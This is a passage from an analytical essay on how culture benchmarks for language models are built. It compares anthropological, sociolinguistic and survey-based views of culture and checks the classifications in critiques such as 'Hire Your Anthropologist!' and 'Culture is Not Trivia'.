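
½ u(£1,500) + ½ u(£500) < u(£1,000)

Here u is how useful a given fortune is to him. Balinese men made such bets often and with enthusiasm. Geertz's explanation is that money in the large fights stands for status. The more money a man bets, the more of his pride and dignity he publicly risks. Among regular participants in these fights, monetary wins and losses roughly evened out over time.

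In support, Geertz lists facts about who bets on whom. A man almost never bets against a bird from his own kin group, and he supports his village's bird against an outsider's. Men who have formally stopped speaking to each other bet heavily against one another. Each fact would make a good multiple-choice question, but a model could learn the answers from the essay without understanding the reasons. A harder test would describe a village with invented alliances and a fight that the essay doesn't cover, and ask who would support which bird. Geertz didn't believe that cultural theory could predict events in the strict sense, but he expected a useful theory to keep making sense of new cases. Scoring such a test would require people who know Balinese villages well enough to judge which answers are defensible.

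Geertz also rejected the anthropologist Ward Goodenough's definition of a society's culture as whatever a person has to know or believe in order to behave acceptably to its members. He replied that knowing how to wink is not winking, just as a Beethoven quartet is not the knowledge needed to play it. This is a reasonable objection to a theory of culture, but it has less force against a test of a chatbot, which doesn't take part in the life of a community and whose users mostly need it to get things right and avoid giving offence. Goodenough's definition suits benchmarks because it leads directly to questions with checkable answers. Designers who test cultural knowledge therefore have support from at least one school of anthropology.

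### Authors, borders and performances

*Writing Culture*, a collection that James Clifford and George Marcus edited in 1986, took the more sceptical view that anthropologists partly construct a culture by writing about it, rather than finding it ready-made. Geertz had already called ethnographies (anthropologists' written accounts of a people) fictions, in the sense of something made. If this is right, no benchmark can have a neutral set of correct answers, but researchers could still measure how much the answers depend on who wrote them. For example, two teams could independently write questions about the same people and check whether the same models score highest on both sets.

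Lila Abu-Lughod's essay "Writing Against Culture" (1991) objects to treating groups as coherent and clearly bounded, because doing so hides disagreement, mixture and change. She was also concerned with power, including how it affects whose voices come to represent a group. A test based on her argument would check whether a model can represent people who disagree with each other. Researchers can easily score part of this by asking a model what share of a group holds each view and comparing its answer with survey data, but this still assumes that the group has a definite boundary. Asking about particular people and their circumstances would be closer to her approach but much more work.

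Akhil Gupta and James Ferguson (1992) and Arjun Appadurai (1996) objected to treating the nation as the natural unit of culture. Political struggles and colonial rule produced today's borders, and people and ideas constantly cross them. A test based on this view would include people whom a country label describes poorly, such as migrants and their children, and would compare grouping people by country with grouping them in other ways. It would be the easiest of these tests to score, because researchers would ask different people but still collect the same kinds of answers.

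For *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked people from 16 countries and regions the same everyday questions. The places included both Koreas, and Indonesia along with one of its provinces, West Java. Answers from Indonesia and West Java had more words in common than those from almost any other pair. Northern Nigeria was among the most distinctive places, but the benchmark has no sample from the rest of Nigeria, so it can't show whether the difference is regional or national.

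In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), the sociologist Erving Goffman treated social life as a performance in which people adjust what they say and do to their role and audience. To test a model on this view, researchers would have to watch how it behaves in an exchange and have judges score its conduct. They might check, for example, whether it declines an invitation from an elder differently from one from a friend.

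Two existing tests are somewhat like this. *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (2024) introduces CASA, a benchmark for models that operate websites on a user's behalf. It places them in culturally sensitive situations and scores whether they notice the relevant norm, tell the user about it, avoid breaking it and remain helpful. *Can LLMs Grasp Implicit Cultural Values?* (2025) gives models stories and asks them to infer the values that the characters imply. The stories supply context, but the values come from the World Values Survey and a similar collection of opinion questions, so the test covers much the same subjects as a questionnaire. In the more complicated stories, it tests only whether models can identify attitudes, because there were too many values to pick out practically.

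### Twenty benchmarks and six faults

*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, by Mai AlKhamissi, Yunze Xiao and colleagues, uses these accounts to criticise existing tests. They chose 20 benchmarks by hand and analysed them qualitatively, because they thought a large survey would obscure the assumptions they were looking for. They considered only public datasets and widely recognised frameworks, and left out several datasets that they credit with real progress, such as PRISM, which collects people's individual feedback on language models. The selection therefore illustrates the faults without showing how common they are.

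They sort the benchmarks by how each frames culture:

- **Knowledge:** facts, traditions and symbols that a model can recall, such as foods and holidays.
- **Preference:** shared moral, social or political attitudes, usually taken from surveys.
- **Dynamics:** what people do with language and stories in a particular situation.
- **Bias:** stereotypes and discrimination in a model's output.

Most of the benchmarks use the knowledge or preference framing. AlKhamissi and colleagues connect the knowledge framing to early trait lists and cite Boas for it, although they earlier describe him as an opponent of trait lists. They recommend that future benchmarks combine all four framings.

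They then identify six faults and mark which benchmarks have each one. Their chart has 21 rows, although they refer to 20 benchmarks throughout.

| Fault | What the designers do | Benchmarks marked |
|---|---|---|
| Platform bias | Rely on sites such as Reddit, X and Wikipedia, with mostly Western, urban users | 20 |
| Nation as culture | Treat a country's borders as the borders of a culture | 6 |
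| Annotators as representatives | Let a few people answer for a whole group | 16 |
| Moral simplification | Reduce moral judgement to rating scales or yes/no answers | 7 |
| Assumed consensus | Treat the majority's answer as correct | 6 |
| Missing context | Remove history, politics and circumstances from the question | 4 |

Their main remedy is for social scientists to help lead every stage, from defining the problem to evaluating the results. They also want members of the communities concerned to help write the scenarios. The nation would remain as one of several ways to describe people. Annotators, who supply or label the answers, could explain their choices, express doubt and disagree. Benchmarks would record those disagreements and accept more than one answer.

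AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend a method called FLEAD, which models each annotator separately so that the majority doesn't outweigh minority opinions. They acknowledge that it can't include communities without digital access. Some of their other suggestions would take little effort, such as publishing all the annotators' answers along with the most common one. Working with social scientists throughout a project would take more, and AlKhamissi and colleagues did not test whether it produces a better benchmark.

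### Do the classifications hold up?

AlKhamissi and colleagues' general criticism is more reliable than their descriptions of individual benchmarks. Their clearest error is to give COCO-LM as an example of culture as dynamics. *COCO-LM* (Meng, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) describes a method of training language models, not a benchmark, and has nothing to do with culture. In this method, one model replaces some of the words in a passage, and a second learns to restore them and to recognise when a damaged passage and a shortened one come from the same original. Meng and colleagues evaluated it on GLUE and SQuAD, which are general tests of language understanding and reading comprehension. AlKhamissi and colleagues themselves call COCO-LM a "pretraining objective" in their appendix.

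BLEnD, by Myung and colleagues, consists of short-answer and multiple-choice questions, such as what preschool children commonly eat as a snack. AlKhamissi and colleagues list it under both knowledge and dynamics, but they describe it as a set of realistic conversations about events such as Diwali. Without COCO-LM and BLEnD, only two of their four examples of dynamics remain: Moral Stories, a set of branching narratives about norms, and CuLEmo, which tests how well models understand emotion across cultures. These corrections strengthen the argument that few benchmarks test culture as something people do.

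AlKhamissi and colleagues make an error in the other direction with CASA. They describe it as a set of survey-style statements, for instance about speaking loudly in public, and criticise it for simplifying morality, but the web-agent benchmark of that name is much closer to dynamics. Their appendix cites a different paper for CASA, about whether arguments have sufficient support, so the shared acronym may have caused the confusion.

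The appendix also wrongly describes *CIVICS* (2024) as a quiz on history and government. *CIVICS* is a collection of statements about values, taken from documents by governments and other official bodies. *CDEval* (2023) uses Hofstede's six dimensions, as the main text of the critique says, but the appendix describes it as a test based on news, social media and literature.

In the column on nations, AlKhamissi and colleagues mark some papers wrongly and miss others. They criticise the SeaExam benchmark for merging Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, but *SeaExam and SeaBench* (2025) reports separate results for Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. They also mark *X-FACTR* (2020), which compares models' factual knowledge across languages. They miss *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which has 1,696 questions about 45 regions such as Bangladesh and Peru, and *NormAd*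 (2024), a test of social etiquette in which one condition tells the model only the country.

The mark for platform bias is the least informative, because it applies to every benchmark but one. *CIVICS* draws on official documents and SeaExam on school examinations. Myung and colleagues wrote BLEnD by hand because sources like Wikipedia leave out everyday life. They recruited some annotators through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, but recruited people directly for eight of the 16 places.

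The criticism of annotators does fit BLEnD. It usually has five annotators per question for each place, and on average only 3.16 of them gave the most common answer. Myung and colleagues accept any answer that at least one annotator gave, so they don't treat minority views as mistakes. But five people are too few to cover the range of a population. If 10% of people would give a certain answer, and each annotator is a random member of the population who gives one answer, the chance that none of the five gives it is:

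(1 − 0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.59

BLEnD reduces the problem by letting annotators give up to three answers, but the annotators are not a random sample, so a model could still lose points for an ordinary reply.

### Thick alignment and thick description by machine

Some researchers want to apply the idea of thick description to how developers build models, as well as to how they test them. In the wider debate about AI, alignment means getting a system to act according to human values. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, calls the current approach "thin alignment", in which developers infer values from people's behaviour and stated preferences, express them as numbers, and optimise systems for those numbers. She argues for "thick alignment", a term she credits to Alondra Nelson. This approach would start with how values emerge from social life and what they mean to the people who hold them,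 give affected communities more authority over interpretation, and protect some parts of life from optimisation altogether.

Schmer-Galunder draws a warning about numbers from forestry. Eighteenth-century German foresters planted timber trees at regular intervals, which made the wood easier to measure and increased production. They also eliminated the undergrowth and the animals living in it. Generations later, the soil had degraded and the forests were more vulnerable to disease and storms. The example shows how a successful measure can hide a loss for a long time, but it isn't evidence that anything similar has happened with language models.

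She argues that anthropologists developed their most influential concepts largely in the service of colonial administrations, imposing outside categories on the peoples they studied and mistaking one society's logic for a universal one. In her view, the discipline is useful now because it has spent most of a century confronting those failures. She compares AI researchers to anthropologists in 1920, who were confident in their methods and mostly unaware of their effects. Her history is a good reason to involve the people concerned in designing a benchmark, since hiring an anthropologist does not by itself prevent outsiders from imposing their categories.

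Her version of the Balinese cockfight also shows how easily a thick description can change in retelling. She describes owners who bet a large part of a year's income at even odds even though one bird is visibly outmatched. In Geertz's essay, a deep bet is irrational because the stake is so large, even when the chances are equal. He describes bets on mismatched birds as a trap that experienced cockfighters set for gambling addicts.

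Schmer-Galunder calls fieldwork, in which an anthropologist lives with people for one to three years, an "impractical" alternative for AI. In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) argue that language models can now partly automate the writing and interpretation of thick descriptions. Large organisations can only respond to information they can process. A music streaming service, for example, can record which songs a person plays, but not whether the person is working or at a party, or what the song means to them. Thick descriptions were too slow for systems with millions of users when only human analysts could write and interpret them.

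They describe thin descriptions as numerical and thick ones as verbal, but Ryle's thin description of the boy's eyelid contains no numbers. They recognise that the thin/thick distinction doesn't exactly match the numerical/verbal one, and that thickness is a matter of degree. The mismatch matters for their proposal because a model could produce pages of fluent text that are still thin. They name five challenges: preserving context, keeping several interpretations open, combining lived experience with critical distance, separating the content of a meaning from its amount, and allowing meanings to change.

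In his essay on thick description, Geertz warned against judging an interpretation by its coherence, since nothing is as coherent as a paranoid's delusion or a swindler's story. This suggests another difficulty for the proposal, because language models are very good at producing coherent text. Someone would have to check their descriptions against what people actually did and said, which brings back much of the human work the proposal was meant to save.

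Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, provide some evidence on how well models read such material. They gave seven models 567 passages from ethnographies, describing rituals in 73 cultures, and asked them to record 121 features. These included the purpose of the ritual, whether people danced and how much discomfort they felt. The researchers compared the results with human experts' using the F1 score:

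F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the features the model reported that the expert also recorded, and R is the share of the expert's features that the model found. A perfect score is 1. For the main set of 115 features, average scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.41. The best models scored above 0.60 on the purpose of a ritual and on movements such as dancing, which ethnographers usually state outright. They scored below 0.30 on features that required interpretation, such as psychological discomfort. Longer passages led to more errors.

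For the other six features, all about people moving or making sounds together, two people coded each ritual. Goodall and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.57, ranging from 0.92 for singing together to 0.25 for general movement. Models tended to do worse where people disagreed. The models also agreed with each other much less than the people did, with an average kappa of 0.23, so asking several models would not reliably correct the mistakes of one.

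The experiment does not test the proposal by Kommers and colleagues directly, because the models had to turn thick descriptions into thin ones rather than write thick ones. A single expert decided the correct answer for almost all of the main features, so some apparent errors may have been reasonable interpretations. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier and some were very small, so newer ones may score higher. Still, the models had the most trouble with interpretation, which a thick description depends on.

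### The case for categories

Goodall and colleagues want models to succeed at this task because they think anthropologists neglect comparison. They criticise "interpretive exclusivism", the view that scholars should interpret cultures and not try to explain them. Researchers have used large collections of coded ethnographies to study how hunter-gatherers learn from each other, how music varies, and why beliefs in witchcraft recur. All of these studies require applying the same categories to many societies.

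Geertz wanted theory to generalise within cases, not across them. He also described turning culture into traits and counting them as a way to escape the fact that cultural analysis is never complete. But a developer may need to know whether a model serves people in Peru worse than people in Spain. Separate interpretations of life in each country, however rich, would not answer that question. The comparison requires a common measure, even one that leaves a lot out.

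*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) makes a similar case for Hofstede's dimensions. Later research has found some of the same differences between countries in new samples, and a meta-analysis of 598 studies found modest links between the original four dimensions and outcomes at work. The paper uses the 2,953 two-choice questions in *CDEval* as a fixed set of contrasts between ways of behaving. It states that the dimensions don't cover all human values, and that its results don't extend to cultural behaviour outside the benchmark. The anthropological objections have much less force against this limited claim than against the claim that a score on such questions measures how well a model understands a culture.

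Another practical objection to thick description is the time it takes. If each region needed one to three years of fieldwork, studying the 45 regions in CulturalBench would take 45 to 135 years of work, and the earliest studies could be out of date before the last were finished. Researchers could draw on existing ethnographies, but these cover some peoples far better than others and may describe life decades ago. A more realistic option is to add context selectively. Test designers could ask annotators what would change an answer, such as the age or religion of the people involved, and write those conditions into the question.

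Good interpretations are also hard to tell from bad ones. Geertz admitted that interpretive work tends to escape systematic assessment because readers either see the point of an interpretation or don't, which he thought was unacceptable for a field whose practitioners call it a science. Critics have applied the complaint to his own work. *Deeper Play* (2015) argues that the cockfight essay contains very little description of particular events after its first few pages. James Clifford and others objected that Geertz treated Balinese culture as a coherent whole, as if all Balinese people thought alike, and that he was writing the cultural text he claimed to be reading. AlKhamissi and colleagues make much the same complaint about benchmarks.

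Anthropologists disagree about whether to keep the concept of culture. Geertz wanted to narrow it so that it would remain useful, while Abu-Lughod argued against the concept itself. Working with anthropologists would therefore not settle what a benchmark should measure. A researcher who followed Geertz could try to write a better account of a Balinese village and test models on it. One who followed Abu-Lughod might refuse to build a benchmark of "Balinese culture" and ask instead about particular people in the village and their disagreements.

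## The argument from sociolinguistics that collected cultural facts are stereotypes

Sociolinguists study, often quantitatively, how people's speech varies with their social lives. They began to worry about crude social categories decades before language model researchers did. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) draw on this work to argue that many collections of cultural facts are collections of stereotypes.

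The argument begins with four aims that papers on culture and language models often mention. A system should be adaptive, giving different answers in different cultural settings. It should be discerning, recognising when adaptation is unwelcome and not repeating stereotypes. It should also be inclusive, working for many cultures, and nuanced, covering each culture in depth.

Researchers who use national surveys can cover dozens of countries but learn little about each. IndoCulture, by contrast, relied on local informants and covered only Indonesia, though it included eleven of the country's provinces. A larger budget would ease this trade-off between breadth and depth, but it would do less to settle when a model should adapt to a user's culture. A model that changes its advice whenever a user mentions being Mexican may stereotype that user, while one that never changes its advice gives everyone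 the answer that suits the dominant group. What people want also depends on the task. Some dialect speakers, for example, may want software to understand their dialect but not to write in it.

### What researchers admit about their own datasets

Zhou and colleagues read the limitations sections of 57 papers from 2022 to 2024, a sample they describe as illustrative rather than complete. In 36% of the papers, researchers defined cultural groups by nationality.

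| Limitation that the researchers stated | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| The work covers only a few cultures | 40% |
| The chosen proxy represents culture poorly | 37% |
| The group's boundaries hide variation inside it | 28% |
| The data may contain stereotypes | 14% |
| The data don't reflect change over time | 12% |

The appendix lists the limitations paper by paper, and about half the papers mention a poor proxy, hidden variation or both. These figures cover only stated limitations, so they probably understate some of the problems. For instance, only 12% of the papers mention change over time, but Zhou and colleagues observe that most of the datasets have no time dimension.

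They attribute these limitations to the lack of a theory of culture. That is plausible for stereotypes and poorly chosen groups, where researchers need a reason to prefer one choice to another. It is less plausible for narrow coverage, because even with a better theory, researchers would still need money to hire more annotators.

### Three waves of research on speech

*Three Waves of Variation Study* (Eckert, 2012) describes how sociolinguists changed their minds about social categories. eCampusOntario's *Language Variation and Change*, an open textbook chapter, illustrates the change with Maisie, a Canadian who usually pronounces the full "-ing" in words like "walking" where others might say "walkin'". A first-wave researcher would explain this by her being a young, white, middle-class woman. A second-wave researcher would explain it by her belonging to a conformist group at her school.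 A third-wave researcher would say that she uses the pronunciation to present herself as articulate and educated.

The first wave began with William Labov's 1966 study of New York City. Labov counted how often people pronounced the "th" in words like "thing" as a "t". This pronunciation was less common among people of higher social class, and less common in formal than in casual speech. Later researchers chose speakers to fill categories such as class, sex and age, and the speakers came to look, in Eckert's words, like "bundles of demographic characteristics".

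Second-wave researchers spent longer in each community and looked for the groups that mattered there. Eckert studied high schools in the suburbs of Detroit, where "jocks" built their social lives around school activities and "burnouts" built theirs around the neighbourhood and the city. Burnouts led in three sound changes that were spreading outwards from Detroit. Students' use of these sounds matched their own group rather than their parents' social class. But only about half the students called themselves jocks or burnouts, so even these local categories left out many people. Some burnout girls, who took pride in being the wildest, used more local speech than the other burnouts. Eckert concluded that ways of speaking point to characteristics, such as toughness, rather than to categories of people.

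Third-wave researchers study how people use speech to create an identity. In Beijing, Qing Zhang compared managers in foreign-owned and state-owned financial firms. Those in foreign firms adopted a pronunciation of tones associated with Hong Kong and Taiwan, and used less of the "r" sound Beijing speech is known for. The managers in state firms never used the imported tone. Classifying the managers by nationality, city or profession would have put both groups in the same category.

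A test that begins "People in Indonesia" resembles first-wave sociolinguistic research, and Zhou and colleagues compare the criticism of national proxies with the earlier criticism of class and gender as categories. The comparison also gives some support to national proxies, because first-wave researchers found real regularities using their categories, even though the categories explained them badly. They found similar class patterns in cities across several countries, including Panama and Iran, and Eckert credits their surveys with wide coverage and replicable results.

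### Five principles about identity

Zhou and colleagues take their theory from Bucholtz and Hall (2005), in *Identity and interaction*, who combine ideas from several fields that study language and society. They set out five principles, which Zhou and colleagues label as follows:

- Emergence: people create identities by speaking and acting. As Kira Hall puts it in University of Colorado Boulder's *Language and Identity*, identity is the product of how people use language, not its source.
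- Positionality: identities include broad demographic categories, local groups and roles that may last only for one conversation.
- Indexicality: words, styles and other signs come to point to identities.
- Relationality: people define identities in relation to each other, for example as similar or different, or as genuine or fake.
- Partialness: an identity is partly deliberate, partly habit and partly what other people perceive, so any account of it is incomplete.

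An exchange that the anthropologist Norma Mendoza-Denton reported shows several of these at work. When Lupe and Patricia, Latina students from rival gangs, meet at their high school, Lupe asks in Spanish what Patricia is looking at. Patricia answers in English that Lupe's Spanish is too poor to use on her. Lupe has used Spanish to claim a Mexican identity, and Patricia disputes the claim. But both treat good Spanish as a sign of being Mexican, so their quarrel strengthens that link. A dataset entry such as "Mexican Americans value Spanish" would leave out who was claiming what and against whom. Zhou and colleagues suggest that researchers look for similar disputes in online comment threads, where users challenge each other and vote on the replies.

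Bucholtz and Hall's principles are about identity, but Zhou and colleagues apply them to culture as a whole. This works well for accents, slang and clothing, which people often use to show who they are. It is less convincing for practical knowledge, such as when to plant rice or which medicines a pharmacy sells without a prescription, because people can share that knowledge without using it to signal anything.

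### "Pop" and "soda"

Many people in the American Midwest call a soft drink "pop", while many other Americans call it "soda". A listener can therefore take "pop" as evidence that the speaker is from the Midwest. The word is a first-order index, a sign that correlates with membership in a group whether or not anyone has noticed the correlation.

Once people notice, the connection becomes something they can talk about. Americans tell each other that Midwesterners say "pop", and a comedian can use the word to suggest a Midwestern character. The word is now a higher-order index. Zhou and colleagues write the two pieces of knowledge in the same form:

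- In the Midwest, people widely accept that fizzy, sugary drinks are called "pop".
- In the United States, people widely accept that Midwesterners say "pop".

The first statement describes how Midwesterners talk, while the second describes what Americans in general believe about how Midwesterners talk. Recordings of people ordering drinks in Ohio would support the first, and a Californian's comment about Midwestern speech would support the second. A researcher who files that comment under "Midwestern culture" has attributed a belief held by Americans in general to Midwesterners.

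The two can also diverge over time. Zhou and colleagues give the example of the "authentic" Pittsburgher, whom people describe as unpretentious, hospitable and fond of sport. This image comes from the city's past as an industrial centre with a working class of immigrant origin. Many residents now work in health care or higher education, but the image remains popular.

Members of a group can also give an index a new meaning. Eckert describes how an old pronunciation of the vowel in words like "right" had simply marked people as islanders on Martha's Vineyard, Massachusetts. It was fading until some islanders revived it, led by fishermen of English descent who were losing control of the local economy to tourism. It then came to mark a particular kind of islander.

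### The argument in steps

Researchers have built several datasets by extracting cultural facts from the web. CultureBank, for example, draws on social media. Applied to these datasets, the argument runs:

1. The datasets consist of statements of the form "in group G, people widely accept belief B", which researchers extract from text that discusses G.
2. A person who writes such a statement has already connected B with G. The text is therefore direct evidence of the writer's view of G, and only indirect evidence of what members of G believe.
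3. Labov used "stereotype" as a technical term for a way of speaking that people openly comment on. Zhou and colleagues extend the term to other cultural habits.
4. The datasets therefore mainly record stereotypes held by the people who wrote the text.

Zhou and colleagues make both a stronger and a weaker claim. The stronger is that such work "can only learn stereotypes", and the weaker is that it primarily studies the stereotypes and studies the cultures "only incidentally". The weaker claim follows from the steps above. The stronger one also requires that what people say about a group contain no information about the group, which is hard to believe. Zhou and colleagues themselves note that higher-order indices grow out of first-order ones, and that the datasets can therefore still be useful.

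### How far the argument reaches

In Labov's sense, a stereotype is a feature of speech that people comment on openly. The comment can be true and harmless, as when a Midwesterner writes "we say pop here". Zhou and colleagues haven't shown the datasets to be false or insulting, as the everyday meaning of "stereotype" might suggest, and they say that they don't mean to dismiss the datasets.

Stereotypes can be accurate, then, but repetition is a poor guide to which ones are. How much a claim found on the web should change a researcher's mind depends on how much more likely people are to post it if it is true:

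odds after reading = odds before × P(people post it, if true) / P(people post it, if false)

Suppose a researcher thinks a claim about Pittsburgh has a 50% chance of being true. If people are four times as likely to post the claim when it is true as when it is false, reading one such post raises the probability to 80%. If they are only 1.2 times as likely, because most of them are repeating what they have heard, the post raises it to about 55%. A thousand posts that copy the same cliché are hardly better evidence than one. This is a problem for any method that treats more frequent claims as more reliable.

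Omissions are a more serious fault, because they would remain even if every statement in a dataset were true. People post about what surprises them, such as culture shock when travelling, but seldom write down what they and everyone around them take for granted. Zhou and colleagues point out that datasets of mined comments necessarily exclude whatever people don't discuss.

The same way of speaking can also mean different things in different contexts. Elaine Chun studied Asian American high school students who sometimes imitated a foreign speaker's English. A student might do this to accommodate immigrant parents, or to make fun of someone at school. A rule that links the style to one group and one meaning would be wrong about one of these uses.

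The argument is much weaker against surveys. Respondents to the World Values Survey give their own views rather than describe their country's, so the survey doesn't rely on anyone's stereotypes. They may misreport their views, but that is a separate problem.

Stereotypes can still come from the model. When researchers ask a model what "people in" a country believe, its answer may be based on outsiders' descriptions of that country. A model could therefore match survey results by repeating stereotypes that happen to be accurate. Researchers could check for this by choosing survey questions on which a country's popular image is known to be wrong.

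Reports by members of a group fall in between. BLEnD's annotators answered questions about what people in their country commonly do, so they too were generalising, though from close experience. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) introduces a benchmark developed from indigenous sources and verified by native speakers. This removes the outsider's view, but people also have stereotypes about their own group, and a book on a people's traditions may leave out the same obvious things as a web forum. Observing what people do would avoid more of these problems, at much greater expense.

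The argument also does not cover everything a model learns. A model can learn from text in which Midwesterners write "pop" while discussing their lunch, as well as from text that discusses how Midwesterners talk. The criticism applies most directly to researchers who extract only explicit statements about a group and use them to test or train a model.

Some stereotypes are also worth knowing because they affect how people treat each other. Silverstein argues in *The dialectics of indexical semiosis* that circulating talk about social life influences how people interpret signs. Eckert describes an experiment by Kathryn Campbell-Kibler in which listeners judged Southerners who said "walking" to be pretentious and Northerners who said "walkin'" to be trying to sound folksy. A model that helps someone prepare a speech should have information about such reactions. It would be more accurate to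 label this information as what listeners expect of Southerners than as a fact about Southern culture.

### Localisation as an alternative

Zhou and colleagues think that general cultural competence is a long way off, but that many projects don't need it. For example, a shopping agent should avoid buying food that breaks a customer's religious rules, and an image generator should show the local currency. They recommend calling this work localisation, the software industry's term for fitting a product to a particular market. Companies were producing programs in many languages long before machine translation worked well, because they had to translate only the text in each program.

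Localisation requires developers to name the task and the audience, and to decide how the system should behave towards the user. A recipe application might suggest local substitutes for an ingredient. A health application might do better to ask patients about relevant beliefs than to guess them from their background. Developers also have to consider that the speaker is a machine. Zhou and colleagues quote an AI-generated podcast in which a host mentions films "your grandma might watch". A human presenter could build rapport this way, but the remark falls flat coming from software, which has no grandmother.

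Zhou and colleagues' main example of choosing an audience is a health chatbot. They suggest that differences in medical literacy may matter more to its users than differences in nationality. Developers could also do more to address differences in literacy, for instance by explaining terms such as "hypertension". Zhou and colleagues didn't test this idea on patients.

Medical literacy itself sorts people into groups, much like education, which Adilazuarda and colleagues list among the demographic proxies. The chatbot would also have to find out how much a user understands. Developers could avoid a further proxy by having it ask, but if it guessed from spelling, language or location, it could stereotype people in a new way. Specifying the task also brings back semantic proxies, since the developers must decide which subjects matter for health.

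Localisation therefore still uses proxies but, unlike the taxonomy, gives developers a way to choose between them. They can group patients by literacy, regroup them by nationality, and see which grouping better predicts who misunderstands the advice. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* likewise asks researchers to make their choices explicit by reporting whether their questions were translated or written locally, which varieties of a language they included, and which communities checked the data.

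Mwesigwa (2025), in *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, praises the case against broad definitions but calls a local focus only "an early sign of success". The title uses the softmax function, which turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, as a metaphor for favouring common expressions over rare ones. He warns that local datasets can also stereotype people if they fix a culture in a narrow definition. He wants researchers to begin by asking "when is culture?" instead of "what is culture?", which is close to asking when a discerning system should adapt. He doesn't explain how to turn the question into a test.

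Other researchers have accepted the criticism while continuing to test facts. *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026) cites Zhou and colleagues for the point that cultural understanding involves more than factual knowledge, then presents a set of questions about Indonesia that take several steps of reasoning to answer. *CultureMINE* lists sociolinguistic competence separately from cultural knowledge among nine abilities that researchers try to measure or improve. Separating them makes the neglect of language use easier to see, although Zhou and colleagues would ask how cultural knowledge and language use are connected.

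Localisation is hardest to apply to general-purpose chatbots. The makers of a recipe application know roughly what their users will ask, but one person may ask a chatbot about a recipe, a funeral and a blood test. Its developers could localise it for the most common or riskiest uses, such as medical advice. For everything else, the model would still have to work out from the conversation who the user is and whether that matters for the answer.

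## How much a person's country explains about their values

Nationality works as a proxy for values if people in one country resemble each other more than they resemble people elsewhere. Researchers can check this with the surveys they already use to score language models. Psychologists and management scholars began testing this decades before the models existed and still disagree about what the results mean.

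### Variance within and between countries

Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. For countries with equal numbers of respondents, it divides exactly into two parts:

total variance = variance of the countries' averages + average variance within the countries

The share of variance that country "explains" is the variance between country averages divided by the total variance in people's scores. It would be 100% if everyone in a country had the same score, and 0% if every country had the same average, in which case knowing where people live wouldn't help to predict their scores.

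Suppose the scores in two countries follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages are half a standard deviation apart. Each average is 0.25 from the midpoint between them, so the variance of the averages is 0.25² = 0.0625. The variance within each country is 1. The share that country explains is:

0.0625 / (0.0625 + 1) ≈ 0.06

The two curves overlap by about 80%. If a researcher picked one person at random from each country, the person from the higher-scoring country would have the higher score only about 64% of the time. Yet a survey of 1,000 people in each country would easily detect the difference, which would be about 11 times its standard error. A difference between countries can therefore be statistically significant even when their people's scores largely overlap.

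The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of group averages is also true of individuals. A developer makes this mistake if their chatbot treats a Japanese user as a collectivist because of Japan's average score on individualism. Correlations across countries may also not hold within them. Even if richer countries score higher on individualism, for example, richer people within a country may not.

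In *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013), the management scholar Brendan McSweeney accuses Hofstede and GLOBE, a later survey of managers in many countries, of more than the usual ecological fallacy of inferring individuals' values from national averages. He argues that they treat national culture as determining behaviour, with no room for other influences or people's own choices. Hofstede's warning against applying his dimensions to individuals doesn't address this objection, because a scholar can avoid scoring individuals and still overstate how much a nation shapes them.

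### The case against countries

By Hofstede's own figure, country explained just 4.2% of the variance in his respondents' answers. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) reports this alongside a later analysis of the same data by Barry Gerhart and Meiyu Fang, who found 1% to 7%. *How Much Does National Culture Constrain Organizational Culture* uses Gerhart and Fang's result to argue that companies in the same country can differ considerably from each other.

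Hofstede compared people who worked for the same company, which removes many of the other differences between respondents. If anything, this should have raised the share of variance that country explains. But a single survey answer is a noisy measure, because people misread questions and change their minds, and this noise counts as variance within countries. Country's share would probably be higher for values that researchers measured more reliably.

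Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz used three sets of data, each with a different way of measuring values, so that their result wouldn't depend on one questionnaire. As Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, describe them, these were:

- Schwartz's own value survey, with 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries
- a questionnaire that describes people and asks how similar the respondent is to each, with 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries
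- the World Values Survey, with 84,887 people in 62 countries

Fischer and Schwartz (2011) found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere rated values connected with autonomy, competence and relationships with others as highly important. Only conformity fit the view of culture as a system of shared meanings, in which people agree within a country and differ between countries. The researchers also ruled out two other explanations for their results, that people rate themselves against those around them and that some populations use rating scales differently. Their conclusion applies to priorities among abstract values, so two countries could both rank fairness highly and still disagree about whether it requires higher taxes.

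Taras and colleagues combined 558 studies that had used Hofstede's questionnaire or a similar one. Country accounted for 16% to 21% of the variance on his four original dimensions, and the other 79% to 84% was within countries. Each data point was the average of a whole sample, such as a group of students or managers, although the result is often quoted as a finding about individuals. Averaging removed most of the differences between individuals, which helps explain why the national share is so much higher than 4.2%. The variance within countries also includes differences in when and how researchers carried out their studies.

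Grouping the samples by occupation, with seven categories, explained nearly half of the variance in power distance, far more than grouping them by country did. Country explained more of the variance in masculinity, 18.5% against 12.8% for occupation. Age and gender explained almost none of the variance. The comparison may overstate the importance of occupation relative to age and gender, because a sample often contains only one occupation but usually contains both sexes and a range of ages.

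Some of the best alternatives to country were characteristics of countries, such as economic freedom, long-term unemployment and corruption. Sorting countries into free and unfree merges them into larger groups, which can't increase the raw variance explained. These characteristics could outperform country only because Taras and colleagues matched them to the period of each study, so one country could be in different categories in different decades. The result is better evidence that national values change with national conditions than that nations don't matter.

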